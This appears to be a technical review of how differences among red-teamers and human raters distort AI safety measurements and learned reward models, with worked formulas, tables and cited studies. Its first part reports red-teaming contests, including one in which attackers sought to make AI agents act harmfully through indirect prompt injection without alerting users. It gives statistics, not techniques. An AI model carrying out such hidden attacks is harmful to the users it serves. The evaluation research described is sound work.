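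Effectiveness also depends on who decides what counts as a success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers and the original workers scored only 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a fallible judge changes a success rate:

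measured rate = t·α + f·(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. If f is 2%, a person who fails 620 times will get credit for about 12 false successes, while a person who fails 28 times will probably get credit for at most one.

The dataset's 38,961 attempts did not include some types of successful attack that Anthropic's own staff found when they attacked the models informally. No worker had tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on computer programs. Ganguli and colleagues think domain experts might have tried this if more had taken part.

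A few people also had a large influence in a recent contest among more experienced attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get AI agents to do something harmful without alerting the user, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The organisers identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote every attack in the largest group, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other participants each wrote all of another group. If the person who wrote the largest group had not entered, the organisers might not have learned how widely the models shared the weakness it exploited.

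The number of attackers seems to have mattered less for the ranking of the models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's number of attackers and how often the attacks succeeded. The success rate could still depend on who the attackers were.

The difficulty of the task also affects how unequal red-teamers appear. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% completed the last one. A developer who tested recruits only on the introductory task would have seen little difference between them.

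### Automation on a public platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 months of activity on Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking language models. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

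Only 3–5% of users automated their attempts by having a program send them. A "case" is everything one user did on one challenge. Users solved 69.5% of the cases where they used automation and 47.6% of the cases where they worked entirely by hand. Of the 347 automated cases, users solved 76.9% of the ones they automated completely and 63.1% of the ones where they also worked by hand. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

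Some of automation's lead probably comes from making more attempts. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the chance of succeeding at least once in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

On Crucible, manual sessions averaged 8 attempts and automated sessions averaged 472.5. If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% in 8 attempts and 61% in 472. Sending hundreds of attempts is a real advantage of automation, but it doesn't require the user to be any better at designing them.

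The figures also don't establish that automation caused the difference, because users chose whether to automate. Users who wrote such a program probably knew more about language models and were probably more determined. Suppose that skilled users solve 70% of challenges and everyone else solves 45%, whether or not they automate. If only skilled users automate, and they also account for a tenth of the manual cases, the success rates will be 70% with automation and 47.5% without it. Those rates almost match the real ones, even though automation has no effect in this example.

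Other biases could push the comparison either way. Mulla and colleagues note that few people write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so users tend to automate the harder challenges, which could make automation look less useful than it is. The researchers also had to infer who was automating from signs such as the number and timing of requests. Of the two language models they used to help, one flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

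Automation also doesn't require an AI assistant, since a simple program can work through a fixed list of prompts. The study therefore measures something related to skill with AI, but not the skill itself. To learn whether a tool helps, researchers would have to decide at random who gets it.

### Editing prompts written by an assistant

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying skill with AI. They recruited 11 practitioners whose jobs involve testing generative AI and gave them an assistant that writes prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person, or persona. Participants described a persona, read the assistant's prompts, and either edited the prompts or revised the persona.

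Participants who made more edits had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (correlation −0.68, 95% interval −0.91 to −0.14). For example, participant P11 wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. P03 wrote more personas than anyone else, made three edits and had no successful attacks.

Perhaps good red-teamers treat the assistant's prompts as first drafts and improve them, while weaker ones keep asking for new drafts. Several participants said the assistant's suggestions were most useful as a source of ideas and that they didn't follow them strictly. If good red-teamers do work this way, editing the assistant's prompts would matter in red-teaming in much the same way as checking its answers matters in rating.

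But each edit is also another chance to succeed. If P11's chance of success was four in nine per edit, someone equally good who made only three edits would have no successes about 17% of the time. Participants who spent their half-hour writing personas had less time for editing, so the two correlations may largely reflect the same difference in how participants used their time. Participants whose edits were working also had more reason to keep editing.

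P03's result is doubtful for other reasons too. P03 said that writing a persona in the first person "felt too close" and led them to hold back, which suggests reluctance more than lack of ability. Deng and colleagues also describe a successful attack by P03 elsewhere in the paper, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

The study had 11 participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can suggest what to test next but can't establish much. Deng and colleagues treat the correlations as hypotheses. The study also can't measure how much the persona tool helped, because everyone worked by hand first and used the tool last, and any improvement could have come from practice.

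### Skill or briefing?

Some of what looks like skill may come from the instructions that red-teamers receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then produced 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises, including Ganguli and colleagues'. They gave every version to the same AI attacker, so differences in results between versions can't come from the attacker's skill. Testing its attacks on five models produced 20,812 usable results.

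The attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time when its instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It succeeded less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). It also succeeded more often with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium ones (14.9%). The examples and definitions came with particular source texts, and there were only five texts, so some other feature of the texts could explain these differences.

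Feffer and colleagues varied the type of harm that the instructions named. Changing the type of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as changing the model under attack. On average, the first multiplied the odds by about 1.24 and the second by about 1.31, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 24% and 25%, respectively.

The experiment had no human participants, and people may depend less on their instructions than a language model does. But if two companies give their red-teamers different instructions, the company with the clearer ones may seem to have more skilled red-teamers. Even when everyone gets the same instructions, poor ones could hurt newcomers more than experts and so exaggerate the gap between them. A developer who finds a wide gap could try rewriting the instructions before replacing anyone.

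### Success rates and coverage

A group's coverage, the number of distinct faults it finds, can move in the opposite direction from its success rate. Suppose ten people make 100 attempts each. They all know how to trigger fault A, which they do in 30% of attempts, and they find no other faults. The developer then replaces three of them with specialists who can't trigger A. Each specialist succeeds only three times, but on a fault that nobody else finds. The group's success rate falls from 30% to about 22%, while its coverage rises from one fault to four.

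| Group | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Distinct faults found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people who know fault A | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 1 |
| Seven of them and three specialists | 1,000 | 219 | 21.9% | 4 |

A manager who ranked the second group by success rate would dismiss the three specialists and miss three of the four faults. Once the developer repairs fault A, the original ten people will find no more faults.

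In general, the expected number of distinct faults found is:

Σⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^nᵢ]

Here pᵢⱼ is person i's chance of triggering fault j in one attempt, and nᵢ is the number of attempts that person makes. The product is the chance that everyone misses fault j. Each fault adds at most one to the total, however often people trigger it. Extra attempts do not help find a fault that nobody in the group can trigger.

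Red-teamers can find every fault on a list of known faults even when few of their attempts succeed. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Only about 3.4% succeeded, yet participants elicited every behaviour on the organisers' list. Feffer and colleagues warn, however, that an exercise can't prove the absence of harms that participants weren't asked to look for.

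Deng and colleagues found a trade-off between attack success and varied wording when they ran their tool without people. Adding one fixed expert persona raised the success rate from 15.3% to 25.7% but slightly lowered the score for varied wording, from 0.592 to 0.580. A fixed persona of an everyday user lowered the success rate to 13.3% and raised the variety score to 0.633. Both measures rose when the tool kept generating new expert personas, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Varied wording is only a rough sign that attacks expose different faults.

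### How recruitment changes a safety estimate

Suppose novices succeed in 0.1% of their attempts against a model and experts in 5%. If experts make a tenth of the attempts, the overall success rate is 0.59%. If they make half, it is 2.55%, and the same model looks more than four times as vulnerable. A company that tests its old model with experts and its new one mostly with novices could report a large improvement even if the two models are equally vulnerable.

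Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only for a stated range of attacks, set of conditions and definition of success. They distinguish measuring such a rate from red-teaming that aims only to prove that a fault exists. One verified success is enough to prove a fault, whoever achieved it. A lack of successes is much weaker evidence that there is no fault, because the testers may not have been capable of finding one.

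Recruitment also affects which faults red-teamers look for. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people who had experienced prejudice against graduates of regional universities in South Korea used that experience to expose the same prejudice in language models. Security specialists from another country might not have thought to look for it.

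Readers of a safety report need to know who did the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the self-reported experience of the 405 people invited to attack a safety system, from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, but not all of them took part. The experience of those who did, weighted by how many attempts each made, would be more informative, since a small minority may make most of the attempts.

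## Models of how unequal evaluators distort a learned reward

A reward model is trained on the choices of many raters, but developers usually treat those choices as if one person had made them all. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point to three well-known RLHF projects that did this, although annotators and researchers disagreed with each other 23% to 37% of the time.

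Researchers have used equations and simulated raters to work out how much harm this assumption does. Their models show how a given pattern of errors would affect training, but not how common that pattern is among real raters.

### One number per rater

The usual model gives each rater j a rationality parameter, βⱼ:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the true rewards, meaning how good the two answers really are. If A is better by one point, a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, compared with 73% for β = 1 and 95% for β = 3. Some versions also allow negative values of β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets β run from −1 to 1, where −1 describes an adversarial worker who tends to pick the worse answer.

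When raters work with an assistant, β reflects how accurate they are with its help. A rater who copies a good assistant can have the same β as one who checks it carefully, so β does not measure skill with AI.

β also has no natural unit, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap in reward. If we double every β and halve every reward, the predicted choices stay the same. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention. A developer can learn that one rater is three times as reliable as another, but only if the two have judged comparable questions.

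### Noise that shrinks and noise that distorts

A developer who ignores β fits the ordinary formula to all the raters' pooled choices. If raters pick the better answer with probability P, the learned gap is ln(P / (1 − P)). The table shows the result when half of the raters have β = 3, half have β = 0.5, and pairs are assigned to raters at random.

| True gap | Better answer chosen, β = 3 | Better answer chosen, β = 0.5 | All raters | Learned gap |
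| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 82% | 56% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 95% | 62% | 79% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73% | 86% | 1.85 |

If every rater had β = 3, the learned gaps would be 1.5, 3 and 6. The less reliable raters shrink all three gaps but keep their order. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more, so the largest true gap is four times the smallest, while the largest learned gap is only 2.3 times the smallest. If A is one point better than B, and B is one point better than C, the table gives 1.31 for each step but only 1.85 for A against C, instead of the 2.62 that the two steps add up to. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't match all three gaps, so it can only approximate them. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single β can represent such a mixed group of raters.

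Even shrinkage is fairly easy to correct. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the language model that best balances reward against drift from its earlier behaviour:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

The number τ sets how strongly the developer penalises drift. If all the gaps are half as large as they should be, halving τ gives the same language model as the correct gaps would have given with the original τ.

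No single τ can correct differences tied to subject matter. Suppose a coding question and a medical question each have two answers, one of which is truly better by one point. If the coding raters have β = 3 and the medical raters have β = 0.5, the reward model learns gaps of 3 and 0.5. With τ = 1, a language model that used to give both answers equally often will give the better coding answer 95% of the time and the better medical answer only 62%. Reducing τ to one sixth raises the medical figure to 95%, but it also weakens the penalty on coding questions so much that the model can exploit any flaw in its coding rewards.

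The distortion can reverse a preference when an answer involves both code and medicine. For example, one response to a request for a program that calculates drug doses might have a bug that lowers its true reward by one point, while another has a medical error that lowers it by two. A reward model that adds separate scores for code and medicine will subtract three points for the bug and one for the medical error, so it will score the more dangerous answer higher.

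An AI assistant can create this problem even among raters who, without help, judge coding and medical questions equally well. If the assistant is reliable on code but poor on medicine, it will raise the raters' β for coding questions and either lower it or leave it unchanged for medical ones.

The developer may not be able to detect the problem from the data either. If one group of raters sees only code and the other sees only medicine, the medical choices look the same whether the raters are unreliable or the answers are nearly equal in quality. Shejole and colleagues prove that their method for learning β and the rewards together behaves well if raters and items are paired at random, but the pairing isn't random when specialists judge only their own subject. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer would need some raters to judge both kinds of question, and would have to know how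 their reliability changes between subjects. Including medical questions with known answers would be a more direct solution.

### When the assistant misleads many raters at once

So far, the raters' errors have been independent, and even the worst raters have done no worse than guess. A shared assistant can break both conditions. On items it gets wrong, suppose that 60% of raters defer and are right 10% of the time, while the other 40% check and are right 70% of the time. A rater chosen at random is then right 34% of the time:

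0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34

The majority vote of five such raters is right 22% of the time. If the raters had worked alone and each been right 60% of the time on these items, the majority vote would have been right 68% of the time.

On these items, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.34 / 0.66), or about −0.66, so it scores the worse answer higher. Careless raters would only weaken the preference for the better answer. Collecting more ratings of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

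The next table extends the example to an assistant that is right on 80% of items. When the assistant is right, raters who defer are right 97% of the time and raters who check are right 88% of the time. The last column shows the accuracy of unassisted raters on the items the assistant gets wrong.

| Raters voting | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All items | Unassisted, assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
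| 1 | 93% | 34% | 81.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 22% | 84.2% | 68% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 5% | 81.0% | 85% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

As the group grows, its overall accuracy approaches 80%, the accuracy of the assistant alone, so the developer is paying many people to reproduce the assistant's answers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, with enough voters, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which voters do worse than chance. In this example, voters do worse than chance on the assistant's errors once more than a third of them defer.

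Shi and colleagues' committees also did worse with help than without it on the items their assistant got wrong. Even without help, they scored below the 50% that guessing would get on a two-option question, so the 60% for unassisted raters in this example may be too optimistic.

Agreement among raters also becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. In the example, 4.2% of the five raters' unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the raters made independent errors with the same average accuracy, the figure would be about 0.06%. A developer who keeps only the unanimous items, hoping for clean data, will keep many of the assistant's errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes a similar point about people who consult several AI systems. A unanimous panel looks the same whether its advisers are all right or all wrong,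 and earlier experiments found that people often treat related signals as independent.

### How many independent raters?

The usual case for adding raters is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a larger majority vote is more accurate and approaches certainty. When errors are correlated, a common way to express the loss is the effective number of raters:

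effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. When ρ = 0, the effective number of raters equals n. For positive ρ, it approaches 1/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* gives the example of ρ = 0.1, where a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

In the example with the assistant, ρ is 0.37. Five raters are therefore equivalent to two independent ones, and 25 are equivalent to only 2.5. This effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't predict accuracy. A majority vote of three independent raters who were each right 81.5% of the time would be right 91% of the time, but the group in the example doesn't reach that accuracy at any size.

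Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, links this correlation to a simple account of how people follow advice. An "opinion leader" who doesn't vote is right with probability p̂. Each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise uses a private judgement that is right with probability p. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, ρ = π². For voters who each follow the leader half of the time, ρ is therefore 0.25, and no number of them is worth more than four. If their accuracies differ, the formula is:

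ρ = π²p̂(1 − p̂) / (μ(1 − μ)), where μ = πp̂ + (1 − π)p

An AI assistant fits the role of opinion leader well. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, and raters follow it 60% of the time and otherwise judge alone with 70% accuracy, the correlation between two raters' correctness (ρ) is about 0.32.

Karge also gives the point at which the majority of a large group stops being dependable. When the leader is wrong, only voters who use their own judgement can be right. With p = 0.7, the majority will then be right only if (1 − π) × 0.7 exceeds one half, which requires π to be below about 29%. This threshold doesn't depend on the leader's accuracy. A better assistant will be wrong less often, but when it is wrong, a large group that follows it more than 29% of the time will be wrong too. The 29% threshold is generous, because the model assumes that raters' own judgement is as good on the assistant's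 errors as on everything else.

Researchers have measured the effective number mostly for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones on preference pairs.

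These figures are weak evidence of how strongly an assistant would correlate human raters' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people, drawn from the same 100 labels, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that human errors are less correlated than AI judges' errors. Much of that advantage could disappear if the people all adopted one assistant's answers.

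Giving raters different assistants may help less than a developer would expect. Kohli's judges were models from seven families, yet their errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

If some raters are better than others, a developer could give their votes more weight. For independent votes, probability theory gives the ideal weights. Start with two answers, A and B, that are equally likely to be right, and let rater i be right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. A vote for A is pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) times as likely if A is right as it is if B is right. Because the votes are independent, we multiply these ratios for everyone who chose A and divide by the ratios for everyone who chose B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into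 addition, so each vote gets this weight:

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

For three raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best rater outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right when all three are right (32.4%), when the best rater and exactly one other are right (43.2%), or when only the two weaker raters are right (3.6%). That adds up to 79.2%, which is worse than the best rater alone. Six of the weaker raters would all have to agree to outweigh the best one.

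If rater j is right with probability σ(βⱼ × gap), then that rater's log-odds weight is βⱼ × gap, so on any one pair of answers the ideal weights are proportional to the raters' β values.

#### Why a shared assistant breaks the rule

The derivation multiplied the ratios because the votes were independent. Two raters who defer to the same assistant mostly repeat one opinion, but the rule counts it twice. In the earlier example, the assistant is right 80% of the time. Over all items, raters who defer to it are right 79.6% of the time, and a rater who checks it is right 84.4% of the time. If two raters who defer support the assistant's answer and one who checks disagrees, the rule gives the first two a combined weight of 2.72 and the checker 1.69, so the assistant's answer wins.

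A better method treats the assistant as a voter and measures what each human vote adds. As before, a and r are a rater's accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by a / (1 − r), and disagreement divides them by r / (1 − a).

| Rater | a | r | Usual weight | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Disagreement divides the odds by |
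| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defers | 0.97 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 3.3 |
| Checks | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Agreement from a rater who defers to the assistant provides almost no evidence that the assistant is right, since that rater would probably have agreed anyway. The odds that the assistant is right start at 4 to 1, and two agreeing votes from raters who defer raise them to about 4.6 to 1. The checker's disagreement then lowers them to 0.8 to 1, which makes the checker slightly more likely to be right than the assistant and the two raters who agreed with it.

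This method requires a and r for each rater, and r is hard to measure when the assistant makes few errors. It also assumes that the raters' remaining errors are independent. Even a rough estimate of each rater's r would be more useful than a precise average accuracy, which mostly reflects how often the assistant was right.

Kohli tested three ways of weighting the nine AI judges. One weighted each judge by its measured accuracy. Another, the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without an answer key. On the main dataset, simple majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, weighting by accuracy 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene 70.7%. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same error rates were right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, accuracy weighting and Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap between majority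 voting and independent judges. The third method, which chose weights to reduce the effect of correlated errors, was unstable. It closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another.

The experiment is a limited test of weighting by accuracy, because the judges' error rates on the main dataset all lay between 28% and 36%, so the weights could hardly change the outcome. Human raters may differ much more. Dawid–Skene's failure is more worrying, because a developer without an answer key has to rely on agreement. Raters who copy the same assistant agree with each other, so a method based on agreement may rate them as the most reliable and rate those who check its answers as careless. The same danger applies to methods that estimate reliability from conflicting labels in real preference data, such as the one in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent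 Human Feedback* (2026).

### Why a less reliable rater can be more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less rational teacher (their word for a rater) is often more informative, so a developer should not always ask the rater with the highest β. A perfect rater picks the better of two answers every time, whether the gap between them is small or huge, so their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. Imperfect raters make more mistakes on close pairs, so how often they make mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

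Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, shows how much one choice reveals about the size of a gap. In this model it equals β²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of picking the better answer. These are the values for a true gap of one point:

| β | Picks the better answer | Information about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
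| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most informative rater here is right about 92% of the time. To estimate the gap equally well, a developer would need about seven times as many choices from the rater with β = 0.5, and almost a hundred times as many from the one with β = 10. So Barnett and colleagues' result is no reason to hire careless people. Very noisy raters reveal little, and moderate noise is an advantage only over a rater who almost never makes a mistake.

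The best choice also depends on what the developer already knows. Barnett and colleagues found that a high β is better when the developer has little idea of the gap between two answers, or doesn't know which is better. A lower β becomes more useful once the developer is fairly sure which answer is better and is unsure only by how much.

They tested this with simulated restaurant recommendations. The program had to learn how much people cared about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food by asking 21 simulated teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, to compare pairs of restaurants. For each question, it calculated which teacher's answer would most improve its estimates on average. After 100 questions, averaged over 100 runs, this method was more accurate than asking a random teacher each time, or always asking the teacher with the highest β or one with β = 1. As expected, the program chose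 teachers with a high β at first and a lower β later.

The simulation's setup favoured noisy teachers. Two restaurants often differed by ten points or more, and a teacher with β = 4 picks the better one 99.97% of the time even when they differ by only two points. The most rational teachers were therefore close to perfect, unlike human raters of difficult AI outputs. A developer could also ask careful raters how much better one answer is, instead of inferring the size of the difference from other people's mistakes.

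#### Known β and unbiased noise

Barnett and colleagues assume that the program is given each teacher's true β and that β never changes. The program needs β to estimate the gap between two answers from how often the teacher picks the worse one. Suppose a teacher's true β is 3 and the true gap is one point, so the teacher picks the better answer 95% of the time. If the program uses a β of 0.5 instead, it will estimate the gap at six points.

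Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β from raters' choices. If two raters judge the same pair many times, the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their β values. For example, a rater who picks the better answer 88% of the time has log-odds of 2, and one who picks it 62% of the time has log-odds of 0.5, so the first has four times the β of the second. In a test with two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues call accurate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two teachers apart but far too large to measure the weaker one's β.

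Without known answers, an annotator's reliability seems to be hardest to learn when the choice is between two options, which is the kind of choice that raters make. *REALM* (2026) learned one expertise score per annotator and ranked the annotators correctly. It scored the reliable annotator between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with several options, close to the true 0.9, but only 0.28 on a task with two options.

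The other assumption is that the noise has no systematic direction. In the β model, raters are most likely to make mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, and with a positive β they still pick the better one more often than not. Raters who defer to a mistaken assistant can be wrong 90% of the time, even when one answer is much better, because their choices reflect the assistant's recommendation rather than the quality of the answers. A program that assumes β = 1 will treat those choices as the raters' own judgements and score the worse answer 2.2 points higher.

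### Choosing whom to ask

A rater may be an expert on one subject and a novice on another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore let β depend on the question. Four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different range of situations, compared clips of a program balancing a pole on a moving cart or making a simulated figure walk. The program then trained on a reward model fitted to the teachers' choices. The table shows the average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

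| Choice of teacher | Balancing | Walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert on the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is large and clear. In balancing, the scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

Choosing the teacher with the highest β worked well in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's study, while Barnett and colleagues often got better results by choosing a less reliable one. These results are compatible because Daniels-Koch and Freedman's teachers were close to guessing outside their speciality, and near-guesses contain almost no information about which option has the higher reward or by how much.

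Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's speciality because the two clips came from different ranges of situations. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by pairing similar clips for which the reward model's predictions were still uncertain. With expert teachers, the average rose from 756 to 794 in balancing and from 890 to 939 in walking, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance. A developer could apply the same idea to human raters, for example by not asking a coding expert to weigh a bug against a medical error.

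Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that always choosing the most expert teacher isn't feasible with real people, because nobody can directly observe a person's expertise on each question. A partial solution is to predict β from what the developer knows about a rater, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does. But in Yu and colleagues' study, radiologists' backgrounds poorly predicted which of them gained from an AI assistant.

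#### Deciding when to ask

Asking an expert takes time and money. In Freedman and colleagues' model, a program decides at each step whether to act on what it has learned or pay for another opinion, and whom to ask. Their method, active teacher selection, tracks how likely each possible set of rewards is and plans several steps ahead.

In one simulation, the program recommended conferences to a student who found some types of research paper more relevant than others. It could learn which types by asking three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Across 20 versions of the problem, each run for 1,000 steps, the program learned the rewards much more accurately when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random. When the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

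The simulation shows that avoiding bad advice is valuable, but it is a weak test of whether noisy advice is useful. Even between the most relevant type of paper, which scored 8, and the least relevant, which scored 1, the professor with β = 0.01 picks the better type only 51.7% of the time. It would take about 10,000 of this professor's answers to distinguish a gap of seven points from a gap of three. The program probably did better mainly because it could ignore two professors who were guessing or nearly guessing. Freedman and colleagues also compared their method with simpler programs that stopped asking after a fixed period, but those programs were at a severe disadvantage because they had to estimate the rewards from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01.

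A second simulation, based on a COVID-19 vaccine trial, had a more realistic range of reliability. The "teachers" were three ways of checking for infection:

| Check | β | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | $62 |

Only active teacher selection both identified the best vaccine and kept the overall reward high, by using few costly tests. A developer faces a similar choice between cheap crowdworkers and expensive specialists. However, the calculation is practical only when there are few possible rewards. Freedman and colleagues say a reward model for a language model would need approximate methods.

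None of these simulations gave the teachers a shared assistant. If the assistant is usually right, a teacher who follows it will seem to have a high β, and a program that selects reliable teachers will query that teacher more often. The program would need a separate estimate of how teachers behave when the assistant is wrong, and it would have to count two teachers who defer to the assistant as little more than one teacher.

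The models also assume that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they recognise it. A rater who carefully applies unusual values will therefore look unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, and that a program might then systematically ask some groups less often. They suggest auditing the estimates for this bias and setting rules for how a program distributes questions among raters.

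## Evidence from preference datasets and annotation pools

Researchers set each annotator's reliability in a simulation, but with real preference data they usually have no answer key and must estimate reliability from how often annotators agree. These estimates show that annotators differ a good deal, but agreement doesn't measure skill with AI, because annotators who copy the same assistant also agree.

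### Estimating reliability without known answers

A July 2026 study, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated annotators' reliability in two public datasets. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. It drew on 227 annotators, four for each pair. The researchers reduced each judgement to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or the two tie. They then used the Dawid–Skene method, the same one that Kohli tried on AI judges, which works like this:

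1. The program guesses the right label for each pair, for example by taking the most common vote.
2. It treats the guesses as correct and works out how each annotator labels each kind of pair. One annotator might choose A on 80% of the pairs where A is better, B on 5% and a tie on 15%.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be right, so annotators with better rates have more influence.
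4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that ties are impossible and A and B are equally likely to be better. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 85% chooses A, and two with 65% each choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.35 / 0.65)², or about 1.64, so A has a 62% chance of being better although it lost the vote. In the next round, the first annotator gets credit for 0.62 of a correct answer and the other two get 0.38 each.

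An annotator's final score is the average of three rates: how often they choose A when A is better, B when B is better, and a tie when the answers tie. The mean score in MultiPref was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. For someone with the average number of labels, about 184, the sampling error is roughly 0.04, so luck alone can't explain that range. Some annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled very few pairs.

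An annotator's score depends partly on how they use ties, so a score of 0.646 does not mean that they pick the better answer 64.6% of the time. Random labeling scores one third on average, while always picking the better answer but never calling a tie scores only 0.667, barely above the mean. A mediocre score may therefore reflect only a reluctance to call ties. The method also has no separate term for how hard a pair is, so an annotator who happened to get pairs that were hard to judge may score lower than one who got easy pairs.

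In the other dataset, HelpSteer2, scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. HelpSteer2 has no annotator IDs, so the researchers treated the first annotation listed for each pair as one annotator's work, the second as another's, and so on up to six. Each position may therefore mix the work of many people. The positions differed systematically, for example in how generous the ratings were, but the range does not show how much individual annotators differ.

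### Training models on the estimates

The researchers used the estimates to replace the simple vote with the most likely label and to discard pairs classified as ties. They also weighted each remaining pair according to how strongly the reliable annotators agreed. Under the published formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5.

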